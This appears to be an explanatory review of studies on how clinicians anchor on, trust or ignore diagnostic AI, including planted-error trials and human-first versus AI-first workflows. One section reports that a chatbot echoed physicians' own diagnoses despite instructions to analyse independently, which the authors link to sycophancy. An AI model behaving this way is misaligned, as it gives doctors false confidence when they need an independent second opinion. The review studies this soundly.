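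The assumptions limit what the theorem implies for hospitals. The theorem assumes that the person must choose from the algorithm's shortlist, but a doctor can diagnose something the AI never mentioned. A completely anchored person also ignores everything she knows about the patient, which few doctors would do. She loses accuracy because she departs from the AI at random. A doctor who knew nothing and always took the first entry would be exactly as accurate as the AI, so the theorem gives no reason to think that trusting an AI is a mistake. It does imply that a doctor can improve on the AI only if she knows something that didn't come from it.

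### Telling bias from sensible trust

Researchers can't tell bias from sensible trust by how often people agree with the AI, because both raise agreement. Accuracy is more informative if it is reported separately for the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong. Even people who sensibly trust a good AI will lose some correct answers when it is wrong, but they should gain more when it is right, after allowing for how often each happens and how much each kind of error matters. In the table above, people using the AI got about 2.6 more answers correct in the 24 cases it got right and about 3 fewer in the 16 it got wrong. A clear net loss would be evidence of misuse if people had been given an honest description of the AI, but if they had been falsely told it was 85% accurate, the loss might only show that they believed the claim.

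The split also needs a comparison with human answers the AI could not have influenced, because a doctor can make the same mistake as the AI by coincidence. These answers can come from comparable people who never see the AI, or from the same people at another time, provided they have forgotten what they saw.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, made both measurements with 227 radiologists, who estimated the probability that a chest X-ray showed each of several abnormalities. The AI gave its own probabilities. The researchers described the AI's record and showed 50 examples of its output, which gave participants a fairer picture of it than Rastogi and colleagues had given theirs. Some radiologists read the same cases with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart. Their later answers showed no pull from AI predictions in earlier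 sessions, which suggests the gap was long enough.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their own assessments towards them, but did not become more accurate on average. They improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and got worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues also had answers from the same radiologists without the AI, so they could estimate what a perfect reasoner would have concluded from the radiologist's own reading and the AI's prediction, and compare that with what the radiologist reported. On average the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

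These two errors can occur together. A radiologist who discounts the AI across the board will adjust her assessment too little when it detects something new, and may still adjust too much when it only repeats what she has already seen. The first error supports Collins's suspicion that people often anchor too little. *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, another experiment from 2026, similarly reports that participants held on to their first assessments although the AI was often more accurate. But people who give the AI too little weight on average can still give it too much in some cases, and the radiologists' accuracy did fall in some of them.

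Agarwal and colleagues asked for probabilities, which lets us measure how much of a change was a mistake. The breathless man's doctor went from 30% to 79%, a rise of 49 points. If the label was fresh evidence, 36 of those points were good sense and 13 were bias. If she had only written "clot" before seeing the label and "pneumonia" afterwards, nobody could have separated the good sense from the bias.

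## How far do wrong AI diagnoses mislead clinicians?

Early labels influenced doctors long before AI produced any. When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a triage nurse types a short reason for the visit, which the doctor can read before meeting the patient. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) searched US Department of Veterans Affairs records for signs that doctors anchored on these entries.

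The study covered 108,019 visits between 2011 and 2018 by people with heart failure who came in short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism. In 4.1% of the visits, the nurse's entry mentioned heart failure, for example as "SOB/CHF", instead of only the symptom. All these patients already had a heart failure diagnosis in their records, so the mention gave the doctor little information that she couldn't have looked up.

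When the entry mentioned heart failure, doctors tested for a clot less often (in 8.8% of visits, against 13.4% of the others). When they did test for one, they started about 15 minutes later. They also ordered a blood test for heart failure more often (78% against 71%). These figures compare visits to the same doctor and adjust for differences such as age, pulse and earlier clots.

Doctors found a clot during 0.08% of the visits with a mention of heart failure and 0.23% of those without. Within 30 days, however, similar shares of the two groups had been diagnosed with a clot (1.2% and 1.1%). Ly and colleagues infer that the mention delayed the diagnosis.

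The difference in testing is well established, but the delay is less certain. Only about 4,400 visits had the mention, and the emergency department found a clot in 0.05% of them (unadjusted), or roughly two patients. At the other group's rate, it would have been about eleven. Inferring a delay also assumes that clots diagnosed weeks later were already there at the visit.

The patients whose nurses mentioned heart failure had spent more time in hospital with it and had fewer risk factors for a clot than the other patients. Ly and colleagues could adjust for what was in the records, but not for everything the nurse knew or for signs such as coughing up blood. A patient who thinks his heart is to blame may also tell both the nurse and the doctor, so the doctor might be following the patient rather than the note. Replying to critics in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* (2023), Ly and Song agreed that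 controlled experiments would be useful. Such experiments are easier with AI, because researchers can choose which diagnosis appears on the screen.

### Wrong answers on scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast X-rays. The researchers chose a grade to show with each image and presented it as an AI's. The first ten grades were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

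When the suggested grade was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced about 25% and the very experienced about 45%.

Some of this drop may not be due to the suggestions. The 12 mammograms might have been harder to grade, and the radiologists never graded the images without a suggestion for comparison. A wrong grade also isn't always a missed cancer. The comparison between levels of experience is more informative because all the radiologists graded the same images.

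A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), did include readings without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI that marked suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery) and once without. On scans where the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers recorded nothing unusual in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers recorded nothing unusual in 19 of 30 either way.

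Each of those groups had only three people, but the pattern is similar to the one in the mammography study. Experienced readers may resist a wrong answer because they can see for themselves what is on the scan or because they trust the AI less, but neither study shows which explanation is right.

An AI can also mislead clinicians by missing a disease. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study that tracked readers' eye movements. The median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also looked at suspicious areas less often and for less time. This looks more like reduced checking than a search for evidence that fits a diagnosis. But cancers an AI misses may also be harder for people to see, which could explain some of the drop in sensitivity.

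### Do explanations help?

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians who can see why an AI reached its answer notice when the reason is bad. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two of the vignettes came without AI, to measure how accurate the participants were on their own.

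About half the participants saw an image-based explanation with each AI prediction. A standard AI with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the level without AI. An AI that the researchers had made systematically biased lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

This is stronger evidence than the mammography study because it includes a comparison with unaided answers. Participants did worse with the biased AI than they had without AI, so its predictions must have led them to get some answers wrong that they would otherwise have got right. A different kind of explanation might have exposed the error, so the result doesn't show that explanations are useless in general. In an interview for Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour called for explanation tools that clinicians can understand.

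### Flawed advice from ChatGPT

At the time of the 2023 experiments, diagnostic AI was mostly software that reads images. A doctor can now describe a patient to a chatbot and receive a list of diagnoses with reasons for each. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors follow a chatbot's mistakes even after training in how to evaluate its answers.

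The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to assess its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, and could use ordinary medical resources as well as recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations and half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors inserted for three of the six vignettes. Consulting the AI was optional, but about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

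Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses, the evidence offered for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

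These scores cover all six vignettes, so they probably understate the effect of the errors, which appeared in only three. If the physicians who received flawed advice matched the others' 90.5% first-choice accuracy on the three sound vignettes, they must have scored about 62% on the flawed ones to average about 76%. On that assumption, flawed advice reduced their correct answers on those three vignettes by nearly a third, but they still diagnosed most of the patients correctly.

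It is hard to say how much of the loss came from being misled, because every physician in Qazi and colleagues' study had access to some version of ChatGPT's advice. If good advice improves diagnoses, a physician who recognised the errors and ignored them would still score below one who had received correct advice. Qazi and colleagues would have needed a third group without AI to rule this out. Jabbour and colleagues could do so by comparing participants' performance with and without AI.

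The trial also had no untrained physicians for comparison. It shows that 20 hours of training didn't fully protect physicians from a chatbot's errors, but the training may have reduced the harm. Qazi's group later tested warning signals as another possible safeguard.

### Mistakes the AI made by itself

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI assistant whose mistakes were not scripted. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with AI-simulated patients. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and suggested questions while the doctor was still talking to the patient. In the other 120, the doctor worked alone and could not look anything up. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases.

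After each consultation, the doctor could submit up to three diagnoses. The correct one was among them in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. The difference was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The doctor's first choice was also correct more often with the assistant (57% against 47.8%), but that difference could be due to chance.

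The assistant also ran when the doctor couldn't see it, so Cusacovich and colleagues could measure how often a doctor would have reached the same diagnosis as the AI by coincidence, including when that diagnosis was wrong. The table uses their published consultation counts, without adjustment.

| AI's leading suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when she couldn't see it | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when she could |
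|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

When the AI was wrong, doctors made the same mistake 57% of the time after seeing its suggestion and 40% of the time without seeing it (middle column). The AI's influence is therefore closer to the difference, about 17 points, than to the full 57%. The adjusted estimate is also 17 points, but it is uncertain, with a confidence interval that runs from 3 points fewer mistakes with the AI's suggestion to 37 points more.

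Doctors agreed with a diagnosis more often when the AI suggested it, by 18 points when the suggestion was right and 17 points when it was wrong. If larger studies confirm this, it would mean that the doctors were not much good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They benefited overall because the AI was right more often than wrong.

The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest cases and to do slight harm on the easiest. This pattern may be partly due to chance, because the researchers called a case hard if doctors without the assistant had often got it wrong. Some cases would look hard only because those doctors were unlucky, and results on them would improve the next time even with a useless assistant. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The results may also differ in ordinary practice, where doctors can look things up.

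### Did a chatbot change doctors' notes?

The largest of these studies, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested a chatbot called PreA in real clinics, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. About two-thirds of the patients talked to PreA for three or four minutes before their appointment. PreA then wrote a report for the specialist that included one to three possible diagnoses, with evidence for and against each. Specialists spent about 15 seconds on average reading the report just before seeing the patient. For the remaining patients, the report gave only age and sex.

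Patients who had used the PreA chatbot by themselves had shorter consultations, averaging 3.1 minutes compared with 4.4. To test whether the specialists had adopted the chatbot's conclusions, Tao and colleagues trained a program to tell which of 876 sets of clinical notes came from patients who had used PreA. Its F1 score, which combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its picks that were correct, was 0.57. Tossing a coin would have scored about the same, since about two-thirds of the notes came from PreA patients.

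Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt the AI's content. It is good evidence against copying, but much weaker evidence that the specialists made up their own minds. The design also made copying difficult, because the report appeared on the patient's phone and the doctor couldn't paste from it.

Suppose the AI's report leads one doctor to change her diagnosis from a clot to pneumonia, and another to change from pneumonia to a clot. The notes as a whole still contain the same two diagnoses, so a program that compares hundreds of notes from different patients is unlikely to detect these changes. Tao and colleagues also counted the diagnoses in each note and found no difference, but replacing one diagnosis with another doesn't change the count.

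Other results suggest the reports may have had some influence. Of the 111 specialists, 72 said PreA was useful in their decisions, and 63 of those named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. The chatbot's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' notes in 66.7% of cases. In most of the remaining cases, the specialist had left that part of the notes blank. Where a comparison was possible, the two agreed more than 90% of the time.

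High agreement doesn't prove influence either, and the trial has no baseline rate of agreement. Patients in the control group never talked to PreA, so there were no AI diagnoses to compare with their doctors' notes. Cusacovich and colleagues solved this problem by running their assistant in the background. Tao and colleagues also didn't establish which diagnoses were correct, so their trial can't show whether PreA misled anyone.

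### Why planted errors overstate everyday harm

Studies with planted errors show how clinicians respond to a wrong answer, but the harm an AI does in practice also depends on how often it is wrong. Researchers plant far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. Three in ten of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, and Qazi's second group received wrong advice on half of its vignettes.

The results of Jabbour and colleagues can illustrate the difference this makes. Suppose that a tenth of the predictions a clinician sees are like those of the biased AI, and the rest are like those of the standard AI with explanations. Her accuracy would change by

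0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 11.3 = +2.8 percentage points.

If half of the predictions were biased, it would change by

0.5 × 4.4 − 0.5 × 11.3 = −3.5 percentage points.

The same clinician, reacting in the same way to each prediction, would gain from the first AI and lose from the second.

Planted errors also fall on different patients than an AI's own mistakes, which are likely to involve confusing cases where a doctor may be wrong anyway. In the simulated consultations where the AI was wrong but doctors couldn't see its diagnosis, they made the same mistake 40% of the time, and they may have made different mistakes in some of the others. A wrong AI diagnosis can only reduce accuracy when the doctor would otherwise have been right, so errors that researchers plant in easier cases can reduce it more.

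The overall effect can be very different when an AI makes errors at its natural rate, as in breast screening. Sánchez (2026) reviews, in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned the mammograms of 105,934 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and the rate of cancers that appeared between screening rounds was no worse. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies, which can't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

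Each wrong answer may still do as much damage in a clinic as in an experiment, or more. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, point out that tired, interrupted doctors may be more prone to bias than people who read vignettes undisturbed, although examining the patient or talking to a colleague may interrupt a mistaken line of thought. Doctors who rarely see an AI make mistakes may also stop checking it, which could make them more likely to miss a rare error. Experiments with planted errors therefore overstate how much harm an AI does across all patients, but they may overstate or understate how often doctors follow any one mistake.

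### Anchoring or trust?

In the AI experiments, some clinicians followed wrong answers they would probably have avoided alone. They may have anchored on those answers, or simply trusted an AI they believed was usually right. Qazi's physicians had good reason to trust ChatGPT, since physicians who received its unaltered advice got nine in ten diagnoses right.

These studies mostly compared final answers, which can't separate the two. The eye-tracking study also recorded where readers looked, but a reader who trusts the AI has good reason to search less.

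Martínez and Martínez make a related criticism of an experiment in which patients suggested a diagnosis to their doctors. The researchers never recorded the doctors' first impressions, so they could not tell whether the suggestion changed those impressions or led the doctors to look for evidence to confirm it. Martínez and Martínez call only the first effect anchoring and the second confirmation bias, but in the selective accessibility account, an anchor works through a search for evidence that fits it.

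One proposed experiment varies whether the cue is a diagnosis or something neutral, such as the fact that this is the 47th patient of the day, and whether the doctor forms her own hypotheses before or after the cue. The neutral cue seems unlikely to reveal much, because the number 47 doesn't point to any illness and merely seeing a number has little effect on judgment. Varying the order is more promising, because a doctor who simply trusts the AI should reach the same diagnosis either way.

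## Does it matter whether the AI or the person answers first?

A hospital that installs diagnostic software has to decide whether doctors see the AI's diagnosis before or after making their own. If doctors anchor on the AI's diagnosis, we would expect them to follow it more often when they see it first.

Asking doctors to answer first may also do harm, because they may hold on to their own mistakes as well as their correct diagnoses. A fair comparison of the two workflows has to include cases where the doctor's first answer is wrong as well as cases where it is right.

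### Radiologists reading X-rays of dogs

In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, 11 veterinary radiologists saw the AI's answers alongside each X-ray, and eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's. Both groups had a median of nine years' experience, and everyone read the same 40 X-rays. The AI displayed its confidence that each finding was present, with a red flag if that was at least 60%. The researchers chose many X-rays on which earlier readers had disagreed, and counted the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists as correct.

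| Measure | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that the radiologist reported as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

The rows that separate right from wrong AI answers cover only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree, because on other findings it is often unclear who was wrong. Seeing the AI's answer first seems to have helped a little when it was right and hurt a little when it was wrong. With so few radiologists, the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The difference in agreement is better supported, since chance alone would produce one this large about 4% of the time.

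The red flags provide stronger evidence of anchoring. Findings with 59% and 61% AI confidence have almost the same evidence behind them, but only the one at 61% gets a flag. Radiologists in the AI-first group reported 48% of findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it, a jump of 28 points. In the human-first group the shares were 40% and 25%, a jump of 15 points. That group changed hardly any answers after seeing the flags, so its jump probably reflects how visible the findings were. The extra 13 points in the AI-first group roughly measure the flag's influence. Both groups could see the exact confidence figures, so a radiologist who weighed them sensibly would have gained little from the flag.

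Seeing the AI's flags first made less difference when the finding needed immediate care. Among flagged findings that did not, the AI-first group reported 76% and the human-first group 65%. Among those that did, the groups reported 67% and 65%. Radiologists may look more carefully when a dog's life is at risk. But the researchers came up with this comparison after seeing their results, so it needs to be tested in a new study.

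Order also affected when radiologists asked for a second opinion. When they reported something that the AI had not flagged, the AI-first group asked for one in 11% of cases and the human-first group in 6%. When they and the AI agreed that a finding was present, the AI-first group asked in 1% of cases and the human-first group in 3%. It is sensible for radiologists to doubt themselves after disagreeing with a good AI, but a radiologist who feels reassured by the AI's agreement is less likely to call a colleague when she and the AI are both wrong. The rates varied widely among radiologists, and some never asked for a second opinion.

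Radiologists who answered first took almost the same time on average as the other group, a little over three minutes per X-ray. One reason may be that those who answered first often spent little time on the AI's answers after recording their own. They changed so few diagnoses that their final answers were nearly the same as they would have been without AI.

A rough calculation suggests how much accuracy the radiologists lost by rarely switching to the AI's answer. Each finding is either present or absent, so whenever a radiologist and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. The human-first group disagreed with the AI on about 11% of findings, and the AI was about 4 points more accurate overall. So the AI must have been right and the radiologist wrong on about 7.5% of all findings, and the reverse on about 3.5%. The AI was therefore right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements,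 but the radiologists had switched to its answer in only about 5% of them.

The human-first workflow therefore protected these radiologists from the AI's mistakes mostly by leading them to ignore it. They also said the AI had helped with 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the AI-first group.

### Skin diagnoses by lay people and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested both orders on much larger groups. They asked 623 lay people whether photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. In a harder task, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of various skin diseases. Each participant judged 12 images. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images shown to each lay person and, on average, 9.5 of the 12 shown to each physician.

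The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer before or after the AI, and to one of four ways of presenting the AI's answer. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence in it. The others also saw a heat map of the relevant part of the image, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

Everyone answered twice for each image. People in the AI-first workflow answered with the AI's answer on screen, then reconsidered after it disappeared. This gave both groups the same number of chances to think about each image, but it made the AI-first workflow less realistic, since hospital software would normally leave the AI's answer in view.

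The second answers were about equally accurate in both orders. For lay people, the 95% confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about 2.6 percentage points either way. For physicians, it allows a difference of up to 9 points, so order could still affect their accuracy a good deal.

The study's abstract makes a broader claim, that showing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. The evidence for this in the main results is a count of "deferential" participants, who gave no correct final answer on any image the AI got wrong. Among lay people, their share was 8.4 percentage points higher in the AI-first workflow, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, this increase could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that read GPT-4V's explanations.

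There are two reasons to be cautious about the physicians' figure. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so an increase of 19 points amounts to three or four physicians. The measure also can't distinguish physicians who deferred to the AI from those who found the images hard. Without the AI, the physicians' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, if the AI got two images wrong, a physician who ignored it completely would still have about a 78% chance of missing both (0.885 × 0.885), and the researchers would then count her as deferential. This problem should affect both orders equally, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them, but it makes the share of physicians counted as deferential hard to interpret.

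The low starting accuracy also complicates Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the physicians were resisting the AI's errors. They inferred this because wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. But the physicians were right only about one time in nine to begin with, so their accuracy could not have fallen much even if they had followed every wrong prediction.

Lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy had much further to fall. They first answered alone, then again after seeing the AI's prediction. On images that the AI got wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points if they saw only the prediction and by 21.1 points if they also read a written explanation. Recording an answer first clearly didn't fully protect them from the AI's mistakes.

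These figures come from the study's preprint, and *Nature Medicine* has since published the study. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu says that how people present a recommendation matters as much as whether it is correct. The findings on written explanations give that view some support, but the findings on order don't, because final accuracy was about the same whether the AI or the person answered first.

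### Physicians working with a chatbot

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, studied 70 US physicians, almost all specialists in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a diagnostic partner.

The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted each case into the chatbot and could read its five possible diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before giving their own answers. The 43 in the human-first group first answered using ordinary resources such as Google or medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, read its response, and revised or kept their answers.

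Two physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group each came from. The AI-first group averaged 85%. The human-first group averaged 75% before seeing the AI's output and 82% afterward. The AI's answers averaged 87% according to the detailed results, but 90% according to the abstract.

The 3-point difference in favour of AI-first could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of human-first to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, so it doesn't show that the two orders are equally good, and a moderate advantage for AI-first remains quite possible.

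The AI-first group was ahead by 8.9% (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps. These account for only 4 of the 19 points, but they are the part of the score most closely tied to what happens to a patient. Physicians earned the remaining points by listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each. The two groups did about equally well on the evidence portion.

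The 8.9% difference is less certain than it looks. It was one of several secondary results, and the more results a study reports, the more likely that one will look impressive by chance. For this comparison, the researchers also used a simple test that treats every case as independent, although each physician completed about four. Answers from the same physician tend to be similar, so such a test can overstate how certain a result is.

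The groups were also unequal in size, which made the comparison less precise, and they differed in more than the order of answers. The researchers randomly assigned whole sessions of up to five physicians instead of individuals, so the groups were more likely to differ by chance. More than half of the AI-first group worked at one Boston hospital, compared with about a third of the human-first group. The chatbot was also supposed to show the human-first group a table comparing their reasoning with its own, but it failed to do so in about a tenth of their cases. The AI-first group could choose whether to see a table.

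Everett and colleagues' trial is limited most as a test of anchoring because, unlike Qazi and colleagues in their trial of flawed advice, they did not deliberately add errors to the AI's advice. The AI scored well above the unaided physicians, so following it usually helped. The trial therefore can't show which order would have better protected physicians from a wrong diagnosis.

Its human-first group shows that people who answer first can still take the AI's response into account. After seeing the chatbot's response, these physicians scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 of their 146 cases, and lower in 12. The radiologists who read the dogs' X-rays had changed almost nothing. One difference is that the chatbot gave reasons and commented on the physician's own answer, while the radiologists saw only flags and percentages. The physicians had also volunteered for a study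 of AI, and 91% of the participants said beforehand that they were open to using it for complex reasoning.

Physicians who answered first may have taken longer. They averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 in the AI-first group, though the difference could be due to chance. Six people in the human-first group had not followed the instructions, for example by pasting in a case without their own answers. Excluding them raised the group's average to 723 seconds, about a minute and a half longer than the AI-first average.

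### When the AI anchors on the doctor

In this trial's human-first workflow, the physician's answers seem to have influenced the chatbot's analysis. The researchers had told it to analyse each case independently before considering those answers, but the answers were already in the conversation.

To check this, Everett and colleagues took 29 of the chatbot's analyses from each group, all about the same two vignettes. They compared each analysis with the three diagnoses that a physician in the human-first group had originally made for that case. The chatbot's own list included all three in 14 of 29 cases (48%) when it had been given those diagnoses, and in 1 of 29 (3%) when it had not. For next steps, complete overlap occurred in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

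The 3% is how often the lists overlapped completely by coincidence. The sample is small and covers only two vignettes, and the researchers ran the comparison after noticing the pattern, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. It doesn't show that the chatbot changed its leading diagnosis, and the chatbot may have listed the physician's ideas to comment on them. Even so, the physician already had three of its five diagnoses, which left room for only two new ones.

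Everett and colleagues connect the result to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

A second opinion of this kind can give a doctor false confidence. Suppose the breathless man's doctor thinks the chance of a clot is 70%, and asks an AI that labels 80% of clots and 10% of pneumonias as "clot". If the AI judges independently and answers "clot", the odds of a clot rise by a factor of 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, and the probability rises from 70% to about 95%.

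Now suppose that half of the time the AI repeats whatever diagnosis she typed in. If she types "clot", it will answer "clot" for 90% of patients who have one (half of them automatically, plus 80% of the other half) and for 55% of patients with pneumonia. Its agreement now multiplies the odds of a clot by only 0.9 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.6. The probability should therefore rise to about 79%, and a doctor who still raises it to 95% is counting her own opinion twice.

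She may also feel reassured just by seeing the AI repeat her diagnosis, as Kourtidis and colleagues suspected happened to physicians who found theirs on a decision aid's list. This is most dangerous when she is wrong, because that is when she most needs an independent opinion.

The problem is avoidable because it comes from how this chatbot received its information. An AI that reads only the scan can't copy the doctor's answer. Telling the chatbot to disregard her answer was evidently not enough, but a hospital could have it analyse the case in a separate conversation and reveal the result after the doctor has recorded her answer. If the copying made the chatbot's advice less useful to the human-first group, an independent AI might also have narrowed the gap between that group and the AI-first group.

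### Making people think before they see the AI

Researchers outside hospitals had earlier tried to reduce overreliance by making people think before they could see or accept an AI's advice, an approach known as cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, describe three of them:

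- People had to wait before the AI's suggestion appeared.
- They could choose whether to see the suggestion at all.
- They had to submit their own answer before seeing it, and then make a final choice.

Buçinca's group found that people who had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. This is the result designers most often hope for from a human-first workflow. The people who answered first also reported less trust in the AI. The participants were lay people, not clinicians.

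Other early experiments were less encouraging. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen found in 2019 that answering first improved lay people's predictions only marginally. A similar 2021 experiment led by Fogliato found neither an anchoring effect nor a difference in performance.

Spillner and colleagues then got the opposite of Buçinca's result. They analysed answers from 298 of the 300 people they recruited online. Participants imagined working in a university support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they saw an AI's prediction and details such as grades, exams passed and unpaid fees. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right about 11 students and wrong about four. They randomly assigned participants to one of the two orders, and about half of each group also saw which facts best supported the AI's prediction.

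Having the person answer first increased overreliance, with or without these explanations. The reported effect on the log odds of accepting a wrong prediction was 0.46, which multiplies the odds by e^0.46, or about 1.6. For example, if someone in the AI-first group had a 50% chance of accepting a wrong prediction, a similar person in the human-first group would have had about a 61% chance. An effect this large would be unlikely if the order made no difference (p = 0.001).

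Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had spent time on their first answer became more open to the AI's suggestion. Alternatively, seeing how often the AI agreed with them may have made these participants trust it when it disagreed. They judged 67% of the students correctly on their own, so the AI would often have agreed with them. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and self-reported trust wouldn't either, since it was only weakly related to how often people followed the AI.

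All the evidence on overreliance in this experiment comes from the same four students. The comparison between the two orders is fair for those four, but a different set of mistakes could have given a different result. The office was also imaginary, so participants had nothing at stake, and they didn't learn during the task whether their answers were right.

The most telling figure may be how often people switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with their first one. Participants did so about 35% of the time, compared with 5% for the veterinary radiologists. Recording an answer first protects it from the AI's influence only if the person is willing to defend it. A specialist with nine years' experience has more reason to defend an answer than someone guessing about a stranger's degree, although Everett's physicians were also specialists and revised many of their answers.

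The 2026 preprint *Bias by Necessity* can add little to this question for now. It reports an effect size of 0.52, but its means and standard deviations imply about 0.8. Neither figure is safe to rely on until someone explains the discrepancy.

### Which order is better?

The results conflict partly because answering first affects right and wrong answers together. Suppose a doctor and an AI each diagnose 100 patients independently:

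- Both are right about 65 patients.
- Only the AI is right about 20.
- Only the doctor is right about 10.
- Both are wrong about 5.

Working alone, the doctor diagnoses 75 patients correctly and the AI diagnoses 85. Suppose that when they disagree, she ends up with the AI's answer 60% of the time if she sees it first, and 40% of the time if she answers first. Among the 10 patients only she diagnosed correctly, answering first preserves 20% more of her correct diagnoses, or two. Among the 20 only the AI diagnosed correctly, it loses 20%, or four. Overall, she makes two fewer correct diagnoses if she answers first.

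The same reasoning gives a general formula:

change in accuracy from answering first = k × (doctor's accuracy alone − AI's accuracy)

Here k is how much less often she adopts the AI's answer in a disagreement when she has answered first. In the example, the change in her accuracy is 0.2 × (75% − 85%) = −2 percentage points. Patients for whom both are right or both are wrong don't affect the result, because her accuracy on them is the same whichever answer she chooses. So if answering first makes a doctor keep her own answer more often, it improves her accuracy when she is better than the AI and reduces it when she is worse.

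In every experiment with usable figures, the AI was more accurate than the people were alone. The radiologists' unaided accuracy in this table is approximate, based on their having changed few of their answers.

| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | about 90% | 94% | AI-first ahead by 1 point, possibly by chance |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | 70% | 83% | No clear difference |
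| Xu and colleagues, physicians | 12% | 79% | No clear difference |
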